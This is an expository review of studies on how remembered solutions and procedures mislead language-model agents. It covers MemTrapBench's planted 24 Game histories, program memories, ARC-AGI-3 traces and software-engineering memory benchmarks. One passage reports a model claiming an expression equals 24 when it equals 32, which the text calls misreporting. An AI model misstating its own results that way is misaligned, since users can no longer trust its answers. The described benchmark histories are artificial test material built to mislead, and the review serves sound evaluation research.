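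The same caution applies to most of the results from Xiong and colleagues, which came from GPT-4o-mini, a small model even in 2024. Stronger models may copy fewer mistakes, but they also have less to gain from a memory. *REM* (2026) tested five models on software bugs, with and without a memory of earlier work. The three weaker models gained 1 to 4 points from a guidance document drawn from that work. The two strongest lost 2 to 9 points, depending on the form of memory, and Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 47.5% to 39.4%. Each model had only one full comparison, so the exact figures are uncertain.

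Filtering out incorrect cases can't prevent an agent from misusing a correct one, such as by applying the tank formula to a tank that never empties. *Hippo* (2026) reports an example from an agent working on GitLab, a website for storing code. The agent had to list the repositories with more than 100 stars to which a user had contributed. There were none, so the correct answer was "N/A", and the agent saved a lesson to return "N/A" if no repository passed the threshold. It retrieved this lesson for three related tasks and answered "N/A" each time, although all three had matching repositories. It failed all eight attempts at each task.

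A later version of the system ignored lucky successes and hid the correct answer from the model that wrote the lessons. The new lesson was to open the user's projects, sort them by stars and check the counts. With it, the agent succeeded in all eight attempts at each of the same three tasks. Both changes were made at once, so it is unclear which one caused the improvement.

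## The 24 Game: remembered solutions against a remembered program

The 24 Game shows how correct stored solutions can mislead a model, and how a different kind of memory can help it. A player gets four numbers and has to combine them into an expression that equals 24, using each number exactly once. The usual rules allow addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and brackets. For 7, 7, 8 and 11, one answer is 8 × (7 + 7 − 11). Only the four numbers change from one puzzle to the next.

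### A hand that needs a factorial

*MemTrapBench* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gave models a history of earlier hands solved with basic arithmetic, such as (6 × 8)/(8 − 6) for [6,8,6,8], followed by a new hand. One new hand, [4,1,1,1], has no solution in basic arithmetic but can be solved with a factorial, the product of all whole numbers from 1 up to a given number. Since 4! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24, the answer is 4! × 1 × 1 × 1. Gemini-3-Flash-Preview found this answer without the history, but with the history in its prompt, it kept trying basic operations and missed it.

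The hand [0,2,2,8] has no solution in basic arithmetic either. Without memory, a model used the convention that 0! equals 1 and wrote 8 × ((2 + 2) − 0!), which is 8 × 3 = 24. With memory, it wrote (8 × (2 + 2)) − 0 = 24, but the left side equals 32.

This wrong answer is an example of an overextended method. The model kept using the operations that had solved the earlier hands, and when they failed, it misreported the result. The answer uses all four new numbers, which rules out value copying and partial substitution.

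### How the benchmark works

Wang and colleagues call a failure a memory trap if

s(ŷ_M) < s(ŷ_∅)

where ŷ_M is the model's response with memory, ŷ_∅ is its response without memory, and s is the quality score. The no-memory baseline is therefore part of the definition. Their benchmark has 1,050 instances in four categories:

- *Cognitive Bias* (350). A method works repeatedly in the history, but the final problem calls for another. The 24 Game belongs here.
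- *Task Boundary* (350). Rules from an old task persist in a new one. For example, a user who earlier required a strict file format for drone logs now just wants a battery voltage as a plain number.
- *Safety* (200). The history sets up a false premise, often for a simulation, and the final question is about the real world.
- *Trauma* (150). A user abuses the model for an answer that was wrong only in a rare case, and the model later avoids that answer where it is right. Wang and colleagues use the name only as an analogy.

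They built the instances in three steps:

1. Write a seed by hand, giving the subject, the trap, the correct answer, and the habit or belief to plant.
2. Have GPT-5.4 expand the seed into a conversation of 18 to 40 turns. The conversation establishes the habit, usually adds unrelated turns, and leads to a final question that requires something else. The question never includes a warning such as "ignore previous rules".
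3. Filter the results automatically, then have human experts check them. Each final question has to be clear and answerable without the history.

Another model, GPT-5.2, marks each response from 0 to 5, generally for correctness, format, relevance and efficiency. The published scores are percentages.

The marking instructions for the 24 Game cover only correctness and format. In other Cognitive Bias problems, the history repeats a laborious method 30 to 40 times before a final question that has a shortcut. The laborious method might still give the right answer, but a model that uses it loses marks for efficiency. A lower score in this category can therefore reflect slow but correct answers as well as wrong ones, and the published scores do not list the 24 Game separately.

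### Scores with and without memory

Wang and colleagues compared having no memory with having the full history in the prompt and with four memory frameworks, which compress or reorganise the history and retrieve parts of it. These are the Cognitive Bias scores:

| Memory | Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.95 | 63.23 |
| Full history | 44.36 | 50.87 |
| SimpleMem | 46.66 | 47.18 |
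| MemOS | 50.00 | 50.10 |
| EverMemOS | 54.23 | 48.80 |
| LightMem | 65.48 | 56.64 |

Every form of memory lowered both models' scores. With the full history, Gemini's score fell by 27 points and Qwen's by 12. LightMem, which compresses the history in stages, lowered scores the least. It may have discarded some of the repetition that establishes the habit, but the experiment doesn't test this.

Averaged over all four categories, Gemini scored 85.16 without memory and between 54.69 and 71.17 with it. A few figures in the other categories look doubtful. LightMem has the same Safety score with both models (69.20), as does MemOS (56.15), and EverMemOS has the same Trauma score with both (86.07). Matches to two decimal places are unlikely to be coincidences, so the table may contain copying errors.

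### What the controls cover

The length of a history might itself lower scores. To test this, Wang and colleagues wrote histories that kept the relevant content but removed the trap. In the Trauma control, for example, the user still explains that a drug is unsafe for a particular child, but without the abuse.

| Category | No memory | History without the trap | History with the trap |
|---|---|---|---|
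| Task Boundary (a subset) | 92.29 | 94.39 | 31.05 |
| Trauma | 86.73 | 84.33 | 69.43 |

The histories without traps lowered scores little or not at all, so the extra text can't explain most of the drop in these two categories. When Wang and colleagues cut the histories with traps to a quarter of their length, the score was 36.03, compared with 31.05 for the full histories, so most of the drop came from the first quarter.

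The length test used the same Task Boundary subset, which seems harder than the rest of its category. The full history lowered the score by 61 points on the subset but by 40 on Task Boundary as a whole.

None of these controls covers Cognitive Bias. The evidence that the earlier hands cause the failures in the 24 Game is the examples and the comparison with no history. That comparison can't separate the effect of the old solutions from the effect of a long prompt, though the other categories make prompt length an unlikely explanation.

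### Did the model make a mistake or learn a rule?

The 24 Game doesn't normally allow factorials, so a model that avoids them may just be following the rules. Wang and colleagues reply that their version permits "higher-order operations", and that the model uses a factorial when it has no memory. They conclude that the failure came from the memory rather than from an assumption that only basic arithmetic is allowed.

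The reply shows that the history changed the answer, but it doesn't rule out that the model learned the assumption from the history. One of their published examples makes this quite plausible. The example contains 20 earlier hands, followed by a request to make 24 from [0,2,2,8]. Neither the hands nor the request mentions factorials. Twelve of the hands have solutions in basic arithmetic, and the stored reply for the other eight is "I tried, but I can't make 24 from these four numbers."

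All eight of those hands have solutions with factorials. For [8,7,8,0], one is 8 + 7 + 8 + 0!, and for [3,1,2,2], one is 3! × (2 + 2) × 1. If the rules allow factorials, the history contains eight false replies, and a model that gives up on the new hand, [0,2,2,8], is repeating a stored mistake. If the rules don't allow them, giving up is the correct response, although the benchmark lists it as the expected failure.

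The answer that equals 32 is wrong under either set of rules, so it is better evidence of harm. A fairer test could state in the final question that factorials are allowed. If the model still missed them, it could not be following a rule inferred from the earlier hands.

Wang and colleagues also wrote the histories to mislead. They acknowledge this and call the benchmark a "diagnostic stress test" rather than a general measure of how useful memory is. The scores therefore don't measure how often an ordinary memory would cause these failures.

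Using a language model as the judge is less of a concern. Wang and colleagues generated three responses to each question in the Task Boundary subset and had a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, mark them too. The average score it gave fell from 95.57 without memory to 40.07 with it, a drop of 56 points compared with 61 for GPT-5.2. This check didn't include the 24 Game either, but a short program could mark that game by evaluating the expression and checking that it uses each number once.

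### Telling the model to check its memories

Wang and colleagues tried to prevent these failures with AdaptiveMem, a set of instructions added to the prompt. It warns the model about the four kinds of trap and gives it a procedure to follow before answering:

1. Identify the current task from the latest question alone.
2. Keep only the earlier material that is clearly relevant to that task and doesn't conflict with it.
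3. If memory and the question conflict, give priority to established facts and safety, then to the question itself, and use as little of the history as necessary.

The instructions also tell the model to answer normally when none of the four risks is present. They require no change to how the agent stores or retrieves its memories.

On a random sample of 200 instances from the whole benchmark, AdaptiveMem raised Gemini's score by 11.8 points with the full history, 14.9 with LightMem and 11.3 with EverMemOS. Qwen gained 4.2, 2.5 and 2.6 points, small enough that chance could explain much of the improvement. On LongMemEval, an ordinary test of long-term memory, scores rose in four of the six combinations and stayed the same in the other two, so the models were not simply ignoring their memory.

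For Gemini with the full history, a gain of 11.8 points would recover about half of what it had lost by using memory. But the instructions list the benchmark's four traps, so they might help less with traps nobody anticipated. Wang and colleagues don't report the gain for each category, and only about a third of the sample would be Cognitive Bias problems.

Ning, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *MemAdapter*, do give results by category. Their method has three stages, which take place after the agent has retrieved its memories:

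1. For each memory, the model imagines several tasks in which it might come up, and notes what the memory could and could not justify in each.
2. The model compares these notes with the actual question and writes an instruction for each memory, stating which parts of the answer it may influence and how strongly.
3. The model writes its answer along with a private record of the source for each main part, and checks that every use of memory stays within the instructions.

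For the 240-litre tank, the first stage might note that the stored formula applies only if the tank drains faster than it fills.

Ning and colleagues tested the method on MemTrapBench with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and five memory systems. They also tested Self-ReCheck, a simpler method that has the model judge which memories are relevant and removes the rest. These are the Cognitive Bias scores, on a scale from 0 to 5:

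| Memory system | No added method | Self-ReCheck | MemAdapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| NaiveRAG | 3.24 | 3.48 | 3.23 |
| A-MEM | 3.08 | 3.38 | 3.39 |
| Mem0 | 3.21 | 3.43 | 3.34 |
| MemoryBank | 2.81 | 3.00 | 3.33 |
| LightMem | 3.31 | 3.53 | 3.38 |

MemAdapter had the best average across all four categories with every memory system, but most of that advantage came from Task Boundary, where it gained 0.74 to 1.50 points. In Cognitive Bias, its change ranged from −0.01 to +0.51, and Self-ReCheck did better than MemAdapter with three of the five systems. Dropping an old formatting rule seems easier for a model than looking for a new method when the old one appears to fit.

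The same researchers ran a small test that answers part of the objection about planted histories. They selected or rewrote 25 problems from each of three benchmarks, and checked by hand that every memory was accurate, harmless and relevant but did not determine the answer. On the 25 problems from MemTrapBench, adding the memory reduced the number of correct answers from 23 to 20. Across all 75 problems, 72 answers were correct without the memory. Adding it made 14 of them wrong, and all 14 wrong answers followed the memory. However, the researchers still chose cases in which the memories could lead to wrong answers and were unlikely to help.

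### A memory that holds a program

The same puzzle gave almost the opposite result in an experiment by Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cheatsheet*. Their system keeps a set of notes that a language model rewrites as it works through a series of problems. For problem x_i and notes M_i, the basic version does two things:

ỹ_i = Gen(x_i, M_i)

M_{i+1} = Cur(M_i, x_i, ỹ_i)

In the first step, the model writes an answer ỹ_i with the notes in its prompt. In the second, the same model acts as a curator and revises the notes in light of that answer. It is instructed to favour methods and code that would help with other problems and to discard details that apply to only one. It never sees the correct answer, so it has to judge for itself whether the solution worked.

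A second version also retrieves the three earlier problems most similar to the new one, along with the model's answers to them. It then updates the notes before answering the new problem.

Suzgun and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two models from 2024, the same 100 hands of the 24 Game. Except in the plainest setup, the instructions encouraged the models to write Python code, which the system would run. The success rates were as follows:

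| What the model had in its prompt | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| The hand and minimal instructions | 10% | 12% |
| Detailed instructions, empty memory | 19% | 10% |
| Detailed instructions, similar past answers pasted in | 6% | 11% |
| Detailed instructions, curated notes | 93% | 14% |
| Detailed instructions, curated notes and retrieval | 99% | 14% |

Early in the series, GPT-4o wrote a program that solves a hand by trying the possible combinations, and the curator saved it. From then on, the model reused more or less the same program. After 100 hands, the usage counter on that entry stood at 99.

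The method is simple and needs no insight. There are 24 ways to order four numbers, 64 ways to choose three operations from four with repeats allowed, and 5 ways to place the brackets, so a program has at most 24 × 64 × 5 = 7,680 expressions to check. A computer can check them almost instantly, while a language model working without running code can try only a few and may get the arithmetic wrong.

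Without memory, the detailed instructions raised GPT-4o from 10% to 19%, and the notes added the remaining 80 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also had notes, but it kept doing the arithmetic by hand, so they never gave it a general method and it gained almost nothing.

### Why the program worked when the old answers did not

The expression 6 × ((8 + 8) − 12) solves the hand [6,8,8,12] but not most others. A program takes the four numbers as inputs and must run again for each hand, so it contains no finished answer for the agent to copy. The program also does the arithmetic instead of the model. If it evaluates (8 × (2 + 2)) − 0, it gets 32 instead of 24 and rejects the expression. GenCache's programs also run on new inputs, so they can serve new shopping requests.

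In the table, GPT-4o scored 6% with old answers in its prompt and 99% with a saved program, but this is not a direct comparison because the old answers were mostly wrong. The system added the model's own earlier work to the prompt without checking it, and a model that solves 6% of its hands leaves very few correct solutions to retrieve. The 6% may therefore reflect mistakes in the retrieved answers as well as the difficulty of adapting an old expression to a new hand.

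A second puzzle helps separate these explanations. Suzgun and colleagues gave the models 250 equations with missing operators, such as 1 ? 2 ? 3 = 6, which becomes true with two plus signs or two multiplication signs. GPT-4o solved 88% with an empty memory and 100% with past answers pasted in. Those answers were mostly right and probably contained working code, so the model could take the program from them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 56.4% with an empty memory, 60.4% with past answers, and 100% with curated notes. The curator added nothing for GPT-4o once the old answers contained a good method, but it accounted for most of Claude's improvement.

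Programs suit these puzzles unusually well. One short program covers every hand, and the agent can check a solution without knowing the official answer, so the curator's lack of correct answers hardly matters. Most professional questions have neither advantage. On 250 engineering questions, GPT-4o scored 53.2% with minimal instructions and no memory, but 44.0% with the basic version of the notes. Suzgun and colleagues warn that a faulty method can spread through similar problems just as a good one does. They also did not repeat every experiment, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

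The two studies of the 24 Game don't contradict each other. GPT-4o's program solved nearly all of its hands, so those hands must have had solutions of the usual kind, and a remembered method helped because it still applied. Wang and colleagues picked final hands that had no solution of the usual kind, so a remembered method failed.

### When the program itself is the wrong method

GPT-4o's saved entry describes the solver as using the operations +, −, * and /. With only these, it would test every expression for [4,1,1,1] or [0,2,2,8] and find no solution. An agent that relied on it in a game that allows factorials would be overextending a method, much like the model that had seen only basic arithmetic in its history. But the agent could see from the empty result that these four operations are not enough, whereas writing "= 24" after an expression worth 32 hides the failure.

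Other programs fail without any such sign. A saved function that applied the tank formula without first comparing the two rates would return −48 minutes for the tank that never empties.

A program can also produce the other forms of error. If its target is hard-coded as 24 and the target in a later puzzle is 36, it will combine the four new numbers to reach 24, which is partial substitution. Making the target an input prevents this, and some agents turn fixed values into inputs as they play a game.

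A mistake inherited from a remembered program can be harder to notice. The hand [3,3,8,8] has the solution 8/(3 − 8/3), which equals 24, but ordinary computer arithmetic rounds 8/3 and gives about 23.99999999999999. A program that accepts only exactly 24 would reject this correct solution every time the hand came up, even if it had solved every earlier hand. Accepting results very close to 24, or calculating with exact fractions, corrects the error.

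Adding factorials to the solver would let it handle the hands from MemTrapBench, but it would then give illegal answers to anyone playing by the usual rules. Making the permitted operations an input, along with the four numbers and the target, would be safer. The agent would still have to find out which operations the player allows, because a request to reach 24 using [0,2,2,8] doesn't specify them.

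## Agents that carry an old value or procedure into a new task

The tank problem and the 24 Game end in a written answer, which a person can check before relying on it. Many agents instead move a piece, heat a substance or edit a program, so a reused value or procedure takes effect at once. In most of the cases below, the old and new tasks differ in a direction, a verb, a software component or the wording of a command, rather than in a number. The exceptions are the board and step sizes that a game-playing agent wrote into its scripts, and the dates and budgets in a test of travel planning.

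### A control that reverses between levels

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive games without instructions. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells, has seven actions and a reset, and must work out what each action does and how to win. Each game is a series of levels. The actions keep their names between levels, but the layout, objects and winning condition change. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (Wu, Passenger and Song, 2026) follows an agent through the 25 public games, which have 183 levels. An earlier version of the agent cleared the first level of one game on the theory that it could push boxes, then failed the second level with the same theory.

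The agent remembers only what it writes to files. A surrounding program logs every action and the resulting grid. The agent writes Python scripts that read the log, model the game and plan moves, and it keeps plain-text notes. There is no similarity search, so an old value carries over to a new level only if the agent retypes it or rereads it in its own files. The researchers compared these files across seven runs: one with Claude Opus 4.7, three with the stronger Claude Opus 5, and three with a much smaller Qwen model.

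In the game m0r0, the horizontal control works in mirror image. The action that brings two markers together on level 4 moves them apart on level 5 and together again on level 6. All three Opus 5 runs carried the direction from level 4 into level 5, where it was wrong.

Two of the three runs repaired the error by turning the direction into an input. In one, the function that solves the level takes the direction as an argument, and in the other, the agent supplies it each time it starts the script. The third run kept the direction as a stored value and edited it.

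| Level | Correct direction | Run that edited a stored value | Two runs that used an input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +1 | Uses +1 | Use +1 |
| 5 | −1 | Starts with +1, fails, changes it to −1 | Start with +1, fail, make the direction an input |
| 6 | +1 | Starts with −1, fails, changes it back to +1 | Try both values and settle on +1 within a few actions |

The edit was right for level 5 but left the wrong value in place for level 6. When a value alternates, an agent that always reuses the last one is wrong at every change, while choosing at random would be right half the time. Making the direction an input forced the agent to choose one before the script could run, though it didn't tell the agent which was correct. With only two possibilities, a wrong choice was easy to discover.

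This is partial substitution, because the agent rewrote its scripts for the new level but kept one old value. That value was a direction, which is a setting rather than a quantity, even if a script stores it as a number.

Wu and colleagues call a fixed value carried into the wrong level the most harmful error they found. It can't have done much harm here, because the run that failed twice still cleared all 183 levels. That run also scored 99.95% on the benchmark's efficiency measure, which compares the agent's number of actions with that of first-time human players. The evidence for the input is also weak, because it comes from one level change in one game, and the three runs used different prompts or settings.

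### Why the first level's record cannot reveal the error

The agent can test a rule against the log without using any moves. After level 4, it might consider the rules "the direction is always +1" and "the direction is +1 on level 4". Both fit every move recorded so far, so the log can't show which is right. Likewise, a stored answer of 48 minutes would pass any test on the original tank. Only a move on level 5 can show that the first rule is false.

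By level 6, however, the log contained both directions. An agent that compared levels 4 and 5 could have concluded that the direction varies and that it should check again. The scripts from the two runs that used an input had this conclusion built in, but it was missing from the notes of all three runs. Those notes list the direction as a fact under each level's heading and the reversal as a correction.

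The agent also never removed an old claim from its notes. In the game wa30, it first wrote that the player occupies two cells, then wrongly changed this to one, and changed it back to two after another 80 actions. All three descriptions remain in the file. The agent can settle such contradictions only by going back to the log.

### Numbers fixed in old scripts

The agent usually avoided stale values by abandoning its scripts. Across the seven runs, it wrote 2,319 scripts before a change of level. Afterwards it rewrote 523 of them (23%), and it never rewrote, called or copied any part of another 74%. Scripts called other scripts 630 times, but only 33 of those calls were to a script from an earlier level.

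One reason is that the scripts contained many numbers specific to one level. In the game sp80, the level 5 simulator starts by setting the board to 19 rows and 19 columns. Level 6 has a different board, so the script is useless there.

When the agent rewrites a script, it can separate the rules of the game from the details of a level. In the game su15, the level 6 simulator kept five functions that described the rules from the level 5 version. It replaced four others, which covered the player's disc, the units that chase it, the other pieces and the winning condition.

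A rewrite can also make a script less flexible. In the game tu93, one Qwen run's level 2 script took the step size as an input, with a default of 2. The level 3 version replaced that input with a table of moves that were all two cells long, the reverse of the repair that worked in m0r0. The run's scripts contained almost one fixed number per line of code. The run cleared only 36 levels, though a model of that size would probably have struggled anyway.

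### A procedure for the opposite goal

An old procedure can do more damage when the agent loses points for a wrong action. ScienceWorld is a text simulation of school science experiments, and its scores can be negative. In *STRATA*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran several agents on 23 of its tasks, including Hermes, an open-source agent that keeps its memories in a single flat collection. On the "find-living" tasks, which an agent without memory solved, Hermes scored −100 with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash and −80 with the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

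Zhu and colleagues explain that Hermes retrieved a procedure whose goal looked similar to the new task's but was the opposite, and followed it step by step. They don't name the procedure. The failure involves a reversed goal rather than a changed number. It resembles an overextended method, since the procedure was presumably right for its original task.

Across all 23 tasks, Hermes averaged 48.3 with the smaller model and 55.8 with the larger one, compared with 75.7 and 80.6 for the agent without memory. A single task that goes from 100 to −100 lowers the 23-task average by 8.7 points, so a few such failures could account for most of the gap. But some of the gap may have causes other than memory, because the agent without memory was a different program, not Hermes with its memory switched off.

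### Retrieving a warning along with the case

STRATA, the researchers' own system, tries to make opposite procedures easier to tell apart. It labels each stored procedure with tags for the application, the operation and the object. The search then scores a procedure against the new task as

s = 0.40C + 0.25G + 0.30T + 0.05W

C is the cosine similarity between the task and the procedure's content, and G is the cosine similarity between the task and a description of when the procedure applies. T is the number of tags the task and the procedure share divided by the number of distinct tags across both, and W measures how many words they have in common. If no procedure scores at least 0.35, the agent gets no memory.

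The tags help, but they may not keep out the wrong procedure. Two of the researchers' examples are "heat tin until it melts" and "cool tin until it solidifies". Suppose each has only two tags, one for the operation and one for the object. They share one tag (tin) out of three (heat, cool and tin), so T is 1/3. If their embeddings are nearly identical, C and G are close to 1, and the score before counting shared words is about 0.40 + 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.75, more than twice the minimum.

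STRATA therefore adds what the researchers call contrast edges, which are links between stored procedures that an agent might confuse:

1. A rule compares the operation tags of the stored procedures with a list of opposites. The list has two pairs, heat/cool and create/delete.
2. The rule links any two procedures whose operations are opposites. Their objects can differ, because a procedure for melting lead could mislead an agent that has to freeze tin.
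3. When the search retrieves one of the linked procedures, the system adds the other to the prompt with a warning not to confuse them.

The researchers tested STRATA without these links, with links that they placed by hand, and with links placed by the rule. These are the scores with DeepSeek-V4-Pro:

| Contrast edges | ScienceWorld | ALFWorld (household tasks) | WebArena (website tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
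| None | 78.7 | 89.5 | 43.8 |
| Placed by hand | 89.8 | 95.4 | 44.9 |
| Placed by rule | 96.7 | 98.6 | 45.6 |

On ScienceWorld, STRATA without the links did no better than the agent without memory. Zhu and colleagues say the rule outperformed hand-placed links because it found matching pairs that a person had missed. Gains on website tasks were small, which makes sense because these tasks contain few opposite operations.

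The ScienceWorld gain is large but may depend on very few tasks. An average gain of 18 points over 23 tasks is 414 points in total, and two tasks going from −100 to 100 would add 400. The researchers also checked the retrieval on only three "trap" tasks. The warning and the right procedure reached the prompt all three times, but a retrieval method that worked half the time would do this one time in eight. Even with the right retrieval, the agent's success depended on the model following the warning.

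Another limitation is that a person has to write the list of opposites. Neither of its two pairs obviously applies to a search for a living thing, so it's unclear whether the links would have prevented Hermes's failure. The links also wouldn't help when the tank's inflow and outflow swap values, because the verbs stay the same.

### Old fixes in software projects

Software tasks often look alike but need different work. *Structurally Aligned Subtask-Level Memory for Software Engineering Agents* (2026) gives the example of "Fix Login Button" and "Fix Login Timeout". Fixing the button often involves the code for the page the user sees, while fixing the timeout usually involves the services or database behind it. An agent that relies on a record of the button fix when working on the timeout could look in the wrong part of the software.

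*MemDev-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often memory helps and harms an agent's work on real projects. Before each test task, the agent worked through earlier tasks from the same project in date order while a memory system stored what it had done. The researchers then froze the memory and ran the test task three times. They used three kinds of history: related tasks only, related and unrelated tasks together, and a longer stretch of 13 to 35 tasks from the project's development. The agent was Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, tested with five memory systems.

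The researchers also had to stop the agent from copying published answers. With unrestricted web access, it often found the original fixes online and solved 93.3% of 344 tasks without memory. When they blocked access to those fixes, it solved 73.2%.

Memory helped most on tasks that the agent had usually failed. On 133 such tasks, its success rate was 35.3% without memory and up to 42.6% with it. On 50 tasks that it had usually solved, the rate was 94.0% without memory. With memory, the five systems averaged 94.9% when the history contained only related tasks and 93.5% when it included unrelated ones.

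To separate the gains from the losses, Chen and colleagues paired each of the three runs without memory with each of the three runs with it, which gives nine pairs per task. Their harm rate is the share of pairs in which the run without memory succeeded and the run with memory failed:

Harm = (1/9N) Σ kᵢ(3 − mᵢ)

N is the number of tasks, and kᵢ and mᵢ are the numbers of successful runs on task i without and with memory. If the agent solves a task in all three runs without memory and in two of three with it, three of the nine pairs count as harm. On the 50 tasks, the harm rate averaged 2.5% with related history and 3.7% when unrelated tasks were mixed in. When the full records of the old tasks were put in the prompt, without a memory system, the corresponding rates were 0.7% and 4.2%.

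### Four ways an old fix goes wrong

The researchers then looked at the 76 tasks that the agent had solved in all three runs without memory. They read the records of the runs that failed with memory and attributed 115 failures to it, counting only those where memory had visibly shaped the decision or edit that failed. The agent attempted each task 45 times with memory (five systems, three histories and three runs each), so these failures make up about 3% of the 3,420 runs.

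They sorted the failures into four kinds, and one failure can belong to several. A real task from the benchmark helps to illustrate them. While working on xarray, a library for handling data, the agent learned that an operation called "where" should keep an array's metadata, such as its units, unless the user asks otherwise. Suppose the next task is to repair a function that squares its input, so that metres become square metres and the old units are wrong. The examples in the last column are invented:

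| Kind of failure | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misapplied transfer | Applies an old solution to the wrong component or stage | Edits "where" again, though the fault is in the squaring function |
| Compatibility mismatch | Relies on a memory whose assumptions don't fit | Makes the squaring function keep the old units |
| Scope expansion | Extends an old solution further than the task requires | Makes every function in the library keep its metadata |
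| Failure to revise | Keeps following the memory despite conflicting evidence | Still keeps the old units after a test fails |

Misapplied transfer was the most common kind of error with all three histories, especially when the history included unrelated tasks. It often happened after the agent had already found the right files, so better directions to those files would not have been enough to prevent it. Failure to revise was the least common and occurred most often with the longer histories. Compatibility mismatches were most frequent when every old task was related to the new one. This fits the results for hard changes in MATH-Perturb, where a closely related solution could mislead a model.

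All four are failures to adapt a procedure or an assumption, and they most closely resemble overextended methods. Chen and colleagues did not separately count cases in which only a number had changed. Their results come from one agent with one model, and reading a record is weaker evidence of cause than replaying the same task with and without the memory. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) describes a similar fault in coding agents, which sometimes apply a previously successful pattern even when it conflicts with the new task's requirements.

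### Rewriting the actions in a stored plan

Sometimes the old plan is sound and only its commands are out of date. *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem on 134 household tasks from ALFWorld. The agent's memory held 252 records of successful attempts, but some of their commands used wording from an older version of the system. For example, a record might contain "put apple in fridge" when the current version accepts only "move apple to fridge".

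With ten of these records in its prompt, Qwen2.5-14B solved 20.1% of the tasks, compared with 72.4% when it retrieved nothing. The researchers then replaced the outdated commands using a fixed table of exact matches and changed nothing else. This altered only 19 of 877 lines but raised the success rate to 82.1%. Shortening the original records to about an eighth of their length raised the rate only from 20.1% to 23.1%, so prompt length was not the main problem.

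The full method, MATE, also removes old instructions and condenses each record into steps with their conditions and effects. It scored 81.3% with about a tenth of the text. Rewriting helps little when the stored commands are already valid. With newly collected records, MATE scored 76.9%, compared with 79.9% for the unaltered records.

Li and colleagues also tried MATE on travel planning, where the old values do include numbers. MATE discards the old trip's route, dates, party size and budget, and takes new ones from the current request. With the larger Qwen2.5-72B, 6.4% of the resulting plans met every requirement, compared with 0.3% without retrieved plans and 11.3% with complete old plans. This shows that removing old values can do more harm than good if useful planning details are lost with them. It doesn't show that the old numbers were harmless, because MATE also left out other parts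 of the old plans.

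## Replacing stored solutions with general lessons

MATE removes the old values from a stored plan when a new task arrives. Many agents remove them earlier by saving a general lesson instead of the solution. If the memory never contains "48 minutes", the agent can't copy it from there.

### From a solved tank to a rule

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory as Belief*, describe BEAM, a system that saves lessons in this way. The agent attempts each problem several times, and feedback marks every attempt as a success or a failure. A language model then compares the attempts and writes short memories, each with a title, a one-line description, and a rule, procedure or check. Two of its instructions concern old values:

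- "Generalize one-off entities, numbers, compounds, and symbols; keep only reusable formulas."
- "Avoid exact answers, options, product names, and computed values unless generally reusable."

Under these instructions, the 240-litre case might become:

- *Title:* Emptying time from net outflow
- *Description:* Finds how long a tank takes to empty while it is also filling
- *Content:* Subtract the inflow from the outflow, then divide the volume by the result: V/(a − b)

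An agent that retrieves this lesson for the 350-litre tank has to take 350, 12 and 5 from the question, because the memory contains no old values that could lead to value copying or partial substitution. The same instructions would probably have excluded the lesson to answer "N/A" that misled the GitLab agent.

A mistake in a stored solution can survive when a general lesson replaces it. An agent that left out the inflow could save the rule V/a, which contains no old numbers but is wrong for every tank with a running tap. BEAM reduces this risk by favouring successful attempts. If every attempt failed, the model may record only a pitfall or a way to check an answer.

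The rule V/(a − b) also omits a condition it depends on, that the outflow is greater than the inflow, as it was in the original problem (8 against 3). A model could add the condition, but it would have to account for a tank that never empties, and nothing in the solved problem suggests one. BEAM's instructions favour concrete checks but don't require a statement of when each rule applies. Storing a general rule instead of a detailed case therefore lowers the risk of copying an old value but raises the risk of using a method where it doesn't apply.

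Xu and colleagues recognise this problem, giving the example of a data search method that works on small problems but runs out of working memory on large ones. BEAM therefore trains a small model to estimate how likely a memory is to help with a particular task. The main model then turns the chosen memories into guidance for that task, and the guidance must not state or hint at an answer.

Across five sets of reasoning and coding problems, BEAM averaged 53.4% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 54.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 48.2% and 48.6% without memory. But BEAM also picked the best of several answers and learned which memories to retrieve, and no comparison replaced its lessons with full solutions, so these gains don't show that removing the numbers helped.

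### Moving from an easier task to a harder one

Hu, Long and Wang (2026), in *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory*, compared agents that saved full records of their actions and observations with agents that saved lessons a language model drew from those records. They used two simulated worlds. In ALFWorld, the agent worked through 200 tasks of the form "put X in Y" and then 200 of the form "put a clean X in Y". Without memory, it solved 95% of the first type and 54% of the second. In BabyAI, where an agent follows instructions on a grid, it moved from a mixture of simple instructions (70% solved without memory) to finding objects (49%).

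The researchers measured how experience of the easier task A affected the harder task B:

Forward transfer = accuracy on B after A and B − accuracy on B after B alone

| World | What the agent saves | After B alone | After A and B | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Full records | 80.5% | 71.0% | −9.5 |
| ALFWorld | Lessons | 65.5% | 72.0% | +6.5 |
| BabyAI | Full records | 53.5% | 46.0% | −7.5 |
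| BabyAI | Lessons | 46.0% | 55.0% | +9.0 |

Experience with the easier task hurt the agent's performance on the harder one when the agent saved full records, but helped when it saved lessons. In the old ALFWorld records, the agent picks up an object and puts it away without cleaning it. An agent that follows these records on the harder task applies a method that doesn't fit. With full records, success dropped by 26.1 points, or about 12 tasks, on the 46 test tasks that the agent couldn't solve without memory, and rose slightly on the other 54.

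The scores favour lessons less than the transfer figures do. In ALFWorld, the two kinds of memory ended almost level, at 71% and 72%, and lessons gained more partly because they started 15 points lower. An agent that only did the harder task would do better with full records in both worlds. On the easier task alone, lessons scored higher, at 97.0% against 92.0% in ALFWorld and 65.5% against 64.0% in BabyAI. When the agent moved from the harder task to the easier one, the form of memory made little difference.

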